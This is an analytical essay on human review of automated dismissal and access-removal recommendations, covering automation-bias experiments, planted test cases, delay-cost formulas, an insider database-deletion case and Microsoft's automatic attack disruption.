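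| Email and AI verdict | Analysts' answer | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly flagged | "Malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | "Malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | "Not malicious" | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | "Not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the AI's malicious verdicts. They spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the group without AI, and the six-point difference between the groups on wrongly flagged emails was not statistically significant. However, each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a plausible range for that difference of 13 points better with the AI to 25 points worse, so the trial can't rule out a fair amount of rubber-stamping.

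Analysts agreed with 54 percent of the wrong accusations they saw, even though they could read the email, links and attachments themselves. For someone facing dismissal, that rate matters more than the six-point difference. The analysts' d′ for flagged emails was about 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the group without AI. If reviewers judged the 218 flags at the same rates, they would dismiss 16 thieves and 108 innocent people.

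That figure is probably too pessimistic for dismissals, because the trial's scoring encouraged analysts to call emails malicious on weak evidence. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they would score best on average by answering "malicious" whenever the chance was above 20 percent. That makes sense for email, where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. An employer that praises its approvers for every thief they catch would create much the same incentive in decisions about people's jobs.

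The clearest effect was on the wrongly cleared emails, where the share of analysts who missed the attack rose from 17 to 46 percent. A reassuring verdict evidently made people stop looking. A line in an evidence file such as "no protected leave found" might similarly stop an approver from checking the leave records. Bono did not test this, but the risk is a good reason to put the leave system's actual reply in the file.

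### Hiring and lending

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened résumés online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. In every scenario except the first, participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI.

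For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, which the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted their choices towards it, and hiring experience made no significant difference.

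The participants may have had little reason to reject the AI's recommendations. The four candidates were about equally good, so any choice was defensible, and no résumé contained a fact that proved the AI wrong. The bias was visible only across many scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence that reviewers fail to catch a biased pattern, like the skewed flags on the night shift in the earlier example, but weaker evidence that an approver would ignore an email confirming a worker's leave.

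*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had performed, either at adding up numbers or at paying back money in a trust game.

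About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants followed it as much as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

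The professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades favoured one applicant by two steps, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But a biased recommendation can change who loses out even when reviewers don't rubber-stamp it. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

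The two experiments had different results on how closely people follow a machine's advice. Payment for accuracy and professional experience may be part of the reason, although experience made no difference among the online participants. The tasks also differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, both experiments found that biased advice produced biased choices.

Approvers of dismissals should in some ways do better than either group, because they consider one person at a time, they can ask that person what happened, and a single record may settle the matter. But they work for the organisation whose software recommended the dismissal. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. That reluctance could matter more in a dismissal than in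 a choice between two strangers.

Earlier research already gave reason to doubt that reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Walter's policy brief (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a more worrying result from Sele and Chugunova, whose human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. The choice of model also matters. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) found that accurate models improved people's performance, but that some models reduced bias in the combined human-AI decisions while others increased it.

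Much of the older work on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine, where people usually find out later whether the system was right, as when a pilot learns whether an engine was on fire. Approvers of dismissals have less chance to learn from their mistakes, because an employer may never find out that a dismissed worker was innocent.

### When reviewers overrule good advice

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations, and some researchers consider this a bigger problem than agreeing too readily. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. They often didn't, so those with AI advice earned no more than those who chose alone. The researchers had not tested their models on new applicants, so they may have overstated the quality of the advice, but the professionals clearly gained little from it.

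Judges also often depart from algorithmic recommendations, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts. In Stevenson and Doleac's studies of sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when a judge would depart from the advice. Black defendants received longer sentences, which the review suggests may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but did significantly worse than the algorithm.

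The phishing trial shows a smaller version of the same trade-off. Bono calculated how analyst review would affect an AI that catches 80 percent of attacks and is right about 80 percent of the emails it flags as malicious. After analysts reviewed the flagged emails, 88 percent of the remaining malicious verdicts would be right, but the share of attacks caught would fall to 70 percent because the analysts would overturn some correct verdicts along with the wrong ones.

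This argument is strong, and supporters of human approval tend to underrate it. An approver who refuses to dismiss a friend but approves the same recommendation for a stranger makes the system less fair. Average figures can hide this. In the 218-flag example, a reviewer who approved 20 percent of the false alarms dismissed 40 innocent people. If the innocent people were split evenly between two groups, the same average could result from approving 10 percent of the false alarms in one group and 30 percent in the other. Ten innocent people would lose their jobs in the first group and 30 in the second. Cheon and Erickson found a similar problem from the workers' side, where managers were the only part of the warehouse system that workers could not predict.

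But human review can also reduce bias. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Decisions by workers who used an algorithm had smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social class than the algorithm would have produced alone. They also improved on the decisions of workers without it. The figures for the algorithm alone are estimates, because it never made the decisions alone. In recruitment, Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. *Man and machine* also describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm.

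The value of review seems to depend on who does it and what information they have that the software lacks. A child protection worker may have spoken to the caller, and a warehouse manager may have seen the conveyor stop. An approver who has only the score can add nothing to it but noise or prejudice. Employers should therefore check who benefits when approvers reject recommendations, as well as how many they reject.

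### Access reviews in bulk

Access reviews require the same judgement many more times. A manager with 12 staff who each hold 40 permissions has 480 decisions to make. At five seconds each, the review takes 40 minutes, but that is too little time per decision to find out what an unfamiliar permission is for. Microsoft Entra lets reviewers go even faster by accepting the software's recommendations with a single selection.

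There is little evidence on how accurately managers do this. The phishing trial is probably the nearest controlled evidence, since its analysts also worked through a queue of similar items, most of them harmless. They were much more likely to miss an attack when the AI had cleared the email. A manager who sees "recommended: keep" beside an old permission may be just as easily reassured. The analysts were paid to make 25 decisions, though, and a manager with 480 to make and other work waiting could easily do worse.

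Careless approval has a different effect in access reviews, where approving usually means that the person keeps the permission. A manager who approves everything locks nobody out but leaves old permissions that an intruder could exploit. Workers risk losing access they need when a manager accepts recommendations in bulk, because some recommend removing access. It seems reasonable to allow bulk decisions for keeping low-risk permissions, and to require a separate decision before anyone loses an account they need for their work.

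Employers can also easily get a rough error rate by counting how many people ask for a removed permission back within a month. This count misses people who work around the problem or are on long leave, as well as permissions that managers wrongly kept. It is still more useful than the percentage of reviews that managers completed.

### What helps reviewers

One proposed remedy is to have approvers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers classified an image, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and then made a final choice. This order let the researchers separate workers who already agreed with the AI from those who changed their minds because of it. An employer could likewise identify cases where the recommendation changed an approver's answer from "keep" to "dismiss",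 and check whether the change was an improvement.

This makes the software's influence measurable, but it does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. Kaya and Bogers found an encouraging link between deliberation and fairness. But participants in the résumé study all screened one set of candidates without advice and still followed the AI on later sets. They never judged the same candidates before and after seeing the advice, so the study is not a direct test.

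An approver reviewing dismissals knows that every worker in the queue has been accused of something, even when the employer hides the score and the proposed measure. The employer could mix in old cases in which the worker was cleared, with the names changed, so that approvers can't assume every file contains an offence. Using files on current workers whom nobody suspects would be an unnecessary intrusion.

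Written reasons are easy to require, but their effect on accuracy is uncertain. If a form asks for a reason only when the approver refuses, agreeing is quicker, so the form should ask for one either way. Approvers should write the reason themselves and mention something they checked, such as a particular shift in the roster. The software's own explanation is no substitute, because approvers could paste it in to agree faster. Sargeant and colleagues also point to research in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct.

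Warnings have a poor record of stopping reviewers from accepting wrong recommendations. The professionals in Italy and Germany knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate but still followed it. The security analysts knew that one in five malicious verdicts was wrong, yet more than half of them accepted the planted accusation. Sargeant and colleagues discuss a more selective warning, a yellow flag that appears only when the prediction is uncertain. They prefer it on legal grounds to withholding the prediction, but say that its effect on decision quality is uncertain. The flag also depends on the model's uncertainty estimates, which can be wrong for some groups even when they are right on average.

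Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test as a kind of bias training. The test measures how quickly people link ethnic groups with high or low status. These participants selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13 percent more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is at best promising.

Limits on workload are sensible because reviewers need time to read each file, but fewer cases don't necessarily make reviewers attentive. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition, even though they were required to review only five conversations a week at minimum. They also couldn't tell whether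 their corrections made any difference.

A new filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and the tutors valued sharing examples with each other, but they still doubted whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't replace information about what happened after an intervention. The study involved a very small group and examined how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. It still suggests that a daily cap on dismissal cases solves only part of the problem. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's findings, similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Somebody has to produce those data first, because ordinary records of approvals and refusals can't supply them.

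### Reading a refusal rate

When approvers refuse only 5 percent of recommendations, a vendor may present this as proof that the software is accurate, and a union may present it as proof that nobody reads the files. Either could be right. Two hypothetical employers each receive 1,000 recommendations:

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Right ones refused | Wrong ones refused | Total refusals | Wrong ones approved |
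|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful approver | 960 | 40 | 14 | 36 | 50 | 4 |
| Poor software, careless approver | 80 | 920 | 4 | 46 | 50 | 874 |

Both employers have a refusal rate of 5 percent, but four people wrongly lose their jobs at the first and 874 at the second. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that an approver is careful either, because they could refuse half the cases at random.

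The problem is that the approval rate depends on three unknown numbers. If *q* is the share of recommendations that are right, the approval rate is

*A* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*

One equation can't determine *q*, *h* and *f*. Planted test cases supply the two that describe the approver. The employer adds cases with known answers to the queue, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones, and counts how many of each the approver approves. With *h* and *f* known, the employer can also work out how accurate the software is on real cases:

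*q* = (*A* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

In the 218-flag example, the careful reviewer approves 57 cases, so *A* is about 26 percent. If planted cases give *h* as 95 percent and *f* as 20 percent, then *q* is about 0.06 / 0.75, or 8 percent, which is the true figure. If the approver treats right and wrong recommendations alike, *h* equals *f* and the formula can't estimate *q*, because the approver's decisions contain no information about the software.

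Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Good test cases for dismissals take more work to make. Bono made sure that no detail of the false explanation obviously conflicted with the email, so that analysts would judge the case rather than spot the trick. An employer could take an old attendance case in which the worker turned out to have been on leave, change the names and dates, and keep the confirmation of leave in the file but out of the software's summary. Someone also has to establish the right answer beforehand. In the security-alert experiment in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), two senior analysts checked the answers before any participant saw the alerts. HR cases need at least as much care, because reasonable people may disagree about whether an absence justifies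 dismissal.

Easy test cases are also useful, because reviewers who miss an obvious problem are unlikely to notice a missing leave record. The résumé study included an unqualified candidate as an attention check, and the AI never recommended that person. Participants still chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15 percent.

A handful of test cases is too few to judge an individual approver. Someone who accepts half of all wrong recommendations would still catch at least four out of five planted ones almost 20 percent of the time. With 40 planted errors, the chance that the same person would catch at least four-fifths is well under one in a thousand. A small firm might need to combine the results of several approvers over a year, and even a large firm should be careful about comparing individual approvers. Approvers should know that they are being tested, but not on which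 cases, and should hear the result soon afterwards. This feedback also gives them some of the information the tutors lacked.

The employer has to keep test cases out of the acting service, so that approving one can't close a real person's account, and exclude them from the real approval rate. The tests cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. If every test involves a missing leave record, approvers will learn to check leave but may still overlook faulty scanners. Dismissals that workers have successfully challenged are a good source of new test cases.

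Walter argues that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that this monitoring prevents harm in the case at hand. An employer can test whether it meets that standard by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. If approvers accept the planted errors about as often as sound recommendations, the employer should stop sending them dismissal cases until better files, more time or different approvers have raised the catch rate.

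## What waiting for approval costs

Even an approver who catches most of the planted errors needs time to review the flags, and some of the flags in the queue are correct. The harm from the delay depends on what someone can do with the worker's access before the approver decides.

Most employees recommended for dismissal over poor performance can do little harm while they wait for a decision. A warehouse worker who earns $25 an hour and reaches 80 percent of her target costs her employer about $5 an hour in lost output, or $200 over a full week of review. Dismissing her by mistake would cost her far more than that in wages, and the employer would have to train a replacement. A few employees are dangerous, such as a forklift driver who keeps hitting the racking, but the employer can take him off the forklift the same afternoon without deciding whether to dismiss him.

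Delay can do far more harm when a login lets someone copy or destroy data. That person may be a worker who has just been told of their dismissal, a worker suspected of theft or sabotage, or an outsider who has taken over a worker's account. After a dismissal, removing access needs no further approval, so any delay comes from whoever carries out the decision. If the employer only suspects a worker, it may need to secure the logs before asking them about it. If the employer suspects a takeover, one phone call to the worker can often establish whether the login was theirs.

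### The Akhter brothers

On 18 February 2025, a software company in Washington, D.C., dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in a single online meeting. The company supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and kept some of their data on its own servers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, identifies it as Opexus, citing Bloomberg. According to HUD OIG, the inspector general's office of the US housing department, the company had discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation.

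Prosecutors set out the next two hours almost minute by minute in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). All times are approximate:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | The company dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb tells him that he is still connected |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database, then deletes it |
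| 4:58 pm | He deletes a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 pm | By now he has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 pm | He copies about 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his company laptop to a USB drive |

By these figures, Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. If he kept an even pace, someone who noticed and cut off his access at 5:10 could have saved about three-quarters of the databases. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost every public records request they had received between 14 and 18 February.

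Official accounts differ on how long the deletions took and who carried them out. HUD OIG's announcement says "the brothers" deleted the databases over "several hours", while the indictment attributes the deletions to Muneeb and says they occurred within 56 minutes. The indictment is probably more reliable because it gives times for individual commands. The longer figure may include what Muneeb did later that evening, such as copying the EEOC files and creating an archive at 11:16 pm.

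The brothers were arrested in December 2025, as prosecutors announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out partway through the hearing, as the judge recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). A jury convicted him on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm.

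Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has since tried to withdraw his plea in handwritten letters from prison. HUD OIG gave 9 September as Sohaib's sentencing date. The prosecutors' case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December without naming the brother.

Approval caused no delay in this case. People at the company had decided to dismiss both brothers, but Sims writes that the company locked Sohaib out and forgot about Muneeb. An acting service that worked from the approved dismissals would have closed both men's accounts automatically. The case is therefore not proof that software should remove access without asking anyone, although opponents of human approval might cite it as such.

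HR should also start the call only after the service confirms that it has disabled every account and ended every open session, because disabling an account does not always disconnect someone who has already logged in. The laptop needs a separate lock. Muneeb copied the EEOC files from the machine itself, and disabling his network accounts might not have stopped him.

The brothers had also done harm before the meeting. According to HUD OIG, on 1 February Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the EEOC and gave it to Muneeb, and the password was later used to access that person's email. Faster approval could not have prevented this, because nobody had flagged anything for an approver to consider.

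### Official time limits

SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that also contains the two-person rule, has separate controls for dismissed workers and for people who pose a risk. Under PS-4, an organisation disables a dismissed person's access within a period it sets. NIST says prompt action is essential after a dismissal for cause, and that organisations sometimes consider disabling the account before telling the person.

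AC-2(13) requires an organisation to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk. The organisation again chooses the period, counted from the discovery of the risk. NIST describes people who pose such a risk as those who, according to reliable evidence, intend to use their access to do harm or will be used by an adversary to do harm. The control therefore applies to suspected insiders and can also apply to stolen accounts.

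Neither control specifies a time limit in minutes or hours. A company that had written "24 hours" into its PS-4 policy could have complied with it on 18 February and still lost all 96 databases. The controls also allow human approval, provided the approver answers within the limit. Employers could reasonably argue that a flag with an 8 percent chance of being right doesn't yet count as discovering a risk, and that the period should start when somebody has confirmed it. That reading gives the approver more time, but it also leaves a real thief with access for longer.

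### How fast intruders move

The most recent figures on outside intruders come from companies that sell automated protection. CrowdStrike (2026) found that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move to another system after first gaining access, a period it calls breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65 percent increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

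Breakout time, which measures how long an intruder takes to reach a second system, can mislead an approver because the intruder may not need one. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who phone employees and pretend to be IT staff to get into a single sign-on account, which opens many programs with one login. One group, which CrowdStrike calls Snarky Spider, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. These calls also make it harder to check with the worker by phone, because the worker may have learned to distrust anyone claiming to be from IT. The approver should have a number that the worker already knows.

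Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* gives 72 minutes as the time from first access to data theft in "the fastest attacks". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* specifies that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that the equivalent a year earlier was 285 minutes. The Unit 42 report covers more than 750 major cases between October 2024 and September 2025.

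Both companies have a commercial reason to publicise short times, since a customer who fears losing data in five minutes is more likely to buy software that acts within one minute. Their cases are also not a random sample of suspicious logins; Palo Alto Networks' figures, for example, come from incidents serious enough to need an outside response team. The trend is still believable because two competitors found it using different measures. Neither company's figures show how much an hour's delay would cost a particular employer, which depends on what the account can access.

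### How long it pays to wait

An employer can estimate how long to wait for an approver from four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the flag is right
- *h*, the loss per hour from a real threat while the access stays open
- *T*, the number of hours between the flag and the approver's answer
- *c*, the cost of blocking someone who has done nothing wrong

Waiting costs something only if the flag is right, so its expected cost is *p* × *h* × *T*. Acting at once costs something only if the flag is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. Waiting is cheaper as long as

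*T* < (1 − *p*)*c* / (*ph*)

In the hypothetical company, 8 percent of flags are right. If a real thief costs the company $10,000 an hour and a wrongful block costs $2,000, each hour of waiting costs an average of $800 per flag (0.08 × $10,000), and blocking access immediately costs an average of $1,840 (0.92 × $2,000). Waiting is cheaper as long as the delay, including the approver's review, is under 2.3 hours.

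The limit changes a great deal from case to case:

| Case | *p* | *h* | *c* | Waiting is cheaper for up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected data theft | 8% | $10,000 | $2,000 | 2.3 hours |
| The same, with a more reliable flag | 50% | $10,000 | $2,000 | 12 minutes |
| The same, on an administrator's account | 8% | $100,000 | $2,000 | 14 minutes |
| The same, for a contractor who would lose more pay | 8% | $10,000 | $5,000 | 5.8 hours |
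| Attendance or output flag | 67% | $5 | $2,000 | 200 working hours |

The last row allows five working weeks, even though two in three flags are right. This estimate is cautious because a wrongful dismissal usually costs much more than $2,000.

The result depends heavily on whose losses the employer includes in *c*. A platform pays a driver nothing while the account is closed, so a wrongful block might cost the platform only a $50 support call. With *c* at $50, the formula allows a wait of about three and a half minutes, and the platform would block nearly everyone immediately. That $50 leaves out the driver's lost income. An honest calculation includes the worker's lost pay, whether or not the employer has to reimburse it.

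The formula also assumes that the loss grows steadily, that a block stops it completely, and that the approver always decides correctly. The first assumption fails for Muneeb Akhter's deletions, which he finished within an hour. An approver who answered at seven in the evening would have saved no more databases than one who answered the next day.

When the damage is that quick, the total possible damage matters more than the hourly rate. With the same *p* and *c*, the break-even point is $23,000 ($1,840 / 0.08). If a thief could do less damage than that in total, waiting is cheaper however long approval takes. Above that amount, waiting makes sense only if the approver can answer before most of the damage is done.

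Approvers' mistakes shorten the limit too. The careful reviewer from the earlier example approves 95 percent of correct flags and 20 percent of false alarms. The wrongful blocks this reviewer approves cost an average of $368 per flag (20 percent of $1,840). If a thief the reviewer clears keeps stealing for another 24 hours, those misses add $960 per flag (0.08 × 0.05 × 24 × $10,000). That leaves $512 of the original $1,840 to cover waiting, enough for 38 minutes.

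Another assumption is that *c* stays the same however long the block lasts. In practice, a worker whose account stays closed until Monday loses more than one who gets it back in an hour. A slow approver therefore makes both choices more harmful, since thieves have longer to steal if the account stays open and innocent people are locked out for longer if it is blocked.

### Nights and weekends

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the approver to start work. An approver who works from nine to five on weekdays is away for four nights of 16 hours and one weekend of 64 hours. A flag that arrives at a random moment in one of these gaps waits, on average, for half its length. Across the 168 hours of the week, the average wait is

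(4 × 16²/2 + 64²/2) / 168 = 2,560 / 168 ≈ 15 hours

That wait comes before any review begins. Only about a quarter of flags would arrive while the approver was at work, and 69 percent would wait longer than the 2.3-hour limit. Halving the review time from 45 minutes to about 22 would reduce the average delay by less than 3 percent.

The timing of real flags depends on what causes them. Many come from staff doing something unusual during working hours, when the approver is also at work. An outside intruder may choose a time when the approver is away, such as a Saturday night, and a dismissed worker may act late on a weekday afternoon. Muneeb Akhter began deleting databases at 4:56 pm on a Tuesday, so an approver who left at 5 pm would have had four minutes to notice.

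An employer can shorten the wait by adding people at other times. With the same random arrivals, the averages are:

| Who can answer | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| One approver, nine to five on weekdays | 15.2 hours |
| The same, plus an office that covers the next eight hours | 10.1 hours |
| Three offices covering weekdays around the clock | 6.9 hours |
| One office, nine to five every day including weekends | 5.3 hours |
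| Weekday office hours, plus someone on call who answers within 30 minutes | 23 minutes or less |

Adding weekend day shifts reduces the average delay more than adding two offices on other continents, because the weekend causes four-fifths of the original delay. Even with those shifts, more than half of the flags would wait longer than the 2.3-hour limit. Of these arrangements, only the on-call rota keeps every flag within the limit.

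### The labour

The reviewing itself is fairly cheap. If the hypothetical company's 218 flags are a year's total and each takes 45 minutes to review, the work takes about 164 hours, or 8 percent of a full-time job. At $60 an hour, that is about $9,800. Having two approvers for every case would double the cost.

These figures hold only if the software has already discarded most of the noise. CrowdStrike reports that its threat-hunting service produces more than 14 million leads a day but sends its customers only about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads. No workforce could review every lead, but this isn't necessary because a lead alone doesn't remove anyone's access. Human approval becomes feasible when the software proposes to block a particular person.

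### Rotas, deputies and priority queues

An on-call rota has to cover the 128 hours a week when the office is closed, which costs about $33,000 a year at a standby rate of $5 an hour. In the example, each of the 18 thieves costs the company $10,000 an hour. The average wait of 15.2 hours costs $2.7 million in total, while an average wait of 23 minutes costs about $69,000. The hourly loss is invented, and few thieves could sustain it for a whole weekend, but the rota would still pay for itself several times over if the loss were a tenth as large.

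The rota is harder on the people who staff it. About 166 of the 218 flags would arrive outside office hours, roughly three a week, and around 150 of those would be false alarms. An approver woken for ten false alarms in a row may not read the eleventh file carefully. The employer can reduce calls by waking people only when *p* × *h* is high and leaving other cases until morning. It should also have the on-call approver decide only about access, since dismissals can wait.

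A deputy who works the same hours as the main approver covers holidays and illness but not weekends. Deputies are much more useful on a rota. If the first person answers 90 percent of flags within 15 minutes, and a deputy does the same for the rest, 99 percent of flags get an answer within half an hour. This assumes that the two are unavailable for unrelated reasons, but a phone outage or a company event could easily make both unreachable at once.

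A priority queue puts the most urgent cases first. It costs almost nothing but makes little difference on an ordinary day, because an approver with 164 hours of work a year rarely has two cases waiting. It helps when one intrusion or faulty rule produces 40 flags in an afternoon. Reviewing them all takes 30 hours, so the last case could wait most of a working week.

The best order for reviewing cases depends on each case's expected loss per hour (*p* × *h*) divided by the time its review takes. Suppose an administrator's account has a 5 percent chance of being stolen and could lose the company $100,000 an hour if it is. Leaving it open costs $5,000 an hour on average. A clerk's account with a 30 percent chance and a possible loss of $1,000 an hour costs $300. If both reviews take the same time, the approver should start with the administrator. A queue sorted by risk score alone would put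 the clerk first, because the clerk's account is six times as likely to be stolen.

An approver can make a quick check before a full review. Phoning a worker to ask whether they have just logged in from a new device might take five minutes, and a "no" justifies closing the account without reviewing the rest of the file. But if the on-call approver takes 15 minutes to respond, the whole process takes 20 minutes, and Snarky Spider needed less than five. For accounts that could lose that much that fast, the employer has to either accept the risk or block access first and review afterwards.

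## Temporary suspension before a person has approved

If an employer blocks access first and reviews afterwards, software acts on a worker before anyone has approved it. A temporary suspension is a reversible block on access or work while a person reviews the case. The argument for letting software impose one alone has four premises:

1. Some threats do most of their damage before an approver can answer.
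2. Software can block access within seconds.
3. A person can undo the block later, so a mistake does little harm.
4. A person still decides anything permanent.

Hijacked accounts support the claim about speed, since an intruder may need less than five minutes to do damage. The claim that a mistake does little harm is weaker, because an employer can restore an account in a minute but can't give back the hours the worker spent without it. The lost income ranges from nothing for some workers to a week's pay for others.

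Even a short suspension is an exception to the recommendation-only design. An employer that wants this exception should use a separate program that can impose a few listed blocks and do nothing else. The program that proposes dismissals shouldn't be able to impose those blocks.

### Measures milder than a locked account

Disabling the account is the most severe of several blocks that software can impose. In rough order of severity, they are:

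| Measure | What it stops | What the worker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| End the open session | An intruder on a connection that is already open | Everything, after logging in again |
| Ask for fresh identification | Someone who has only the password | Everything, after confirming who they are |
| Block exports | Copying files to a USB drive, a private email address or an outside site | Read, edit and share files with colleagues |
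| Remove administrator rights | Deleting databases or changing other people's accounts | Ordinary work |
| Disable the account | Almost anything done through the account | Only work that needs no login |

The right measure depends more on the suspected harm than on the risk score. If someone may have stolen a password, the software can ask the user to verify their identity again, which takes the real account holder about a minute. A false alarm then costs perhaps a dollar of working time, so there is no point in waiting for an approver. If nobody completes the check within ten minutes, there is more reason to disable the account.

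The same request is useless against insiders. All 18 thieves in the hypothetical company would pass it because they are who they claim to be. Blocking exports would stop most of them from taking data and let the 200 innocent people the detector flagged continue most of their work. If each innocent person loses 20 minutes of an eight-hour day to the export block, together they lose about 67 hours, compared with 1,600 hours if their accounts were disabled for the day.

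An export block would not have stopped Muneeb Akhter from deleting 96 databases, though, because he didn't need to copy anything to delete them. Removing his administrator rights might have stopped him. An employer that suspects sabotage therefore needs a different block from one that suspects theft, and an employer that can't tell which it faces may have to use both.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

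Microsoft's Defender security software has a function called automatic attack disruption that can disable a worker's account without a person's approval. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from devices, logins, email and cloud programs into a single incident, identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and blocks them. Microsoft contrasts this with blocking on a single suspicious sign, so one login from a new country should not be enough to disable an account. In a typical incident, an intruder might be using a hijacked mailbox to ask the finance department for payments.

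Microsoft puts its confidence level for these blocks at 99 percent or higher, and by confidence it means precision, the share of detections that turn out to be right. It runs new detectors in an audit mode first and then releases them gradually. Precision of 99 percent is a much stronger claim than "catches 90 percent of thieves", because precision already accounts for the base rate. At that precision, and with the costs used earlier, the waiting rule would give an approver about seven seconds to answer.

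The vendor calculated the figure from its own data and its own judgement of which detections were right. The figure also measures only whether an attack occurred, and the account's owner is usually not at fault for an attack. If each detection disables one account, about one of every 100 workers locked out was never under attack, and most of the other 99 are victims of password theft. A disabled account is therefore poor evidence of misconduct and gives the employer no reason to stop anyone's pay.

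The function also has milder options. It can isolate a device from most of the network or "contain" a user, which restricts the account's logins and file access on devices that Defender protects but leaves the account switched on. To disable a user, it turns off the account in Entra ID, in Active Directory (Microsoft's older identity system, which many firms run on their own servers), or in both. Preview versions extend the function to identity services from Okta and Amazon.

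Administrators can exclude particular users, devices and network addresses from automatic blocks, although Microsoft advises against this because it can weaken protection. Security staff can undo any block. Microsoft says they can re-enable an account after they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating.

Microsoft calls device isolation time-limited and user containment temporary, but its description gives no time limit for a disabled account. On that description, a person whose account is disabled stays locked out until someone restores it, even after their laptop's isolation expires.

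An older example from Microsoft shows why customers accept suspension before approval. About half an hour after an attack began, intruders used a hijacked account to try to encrypt a company's machines remotely. Microsoft's Defender software had already contained the account, and the devices it protected were not encrypted. The intruders tried again later that day through other accounts. An on-call approver who took 15 minutes to respond and 45 to review the file would have finished about half an hour too late to stop the first attempt.

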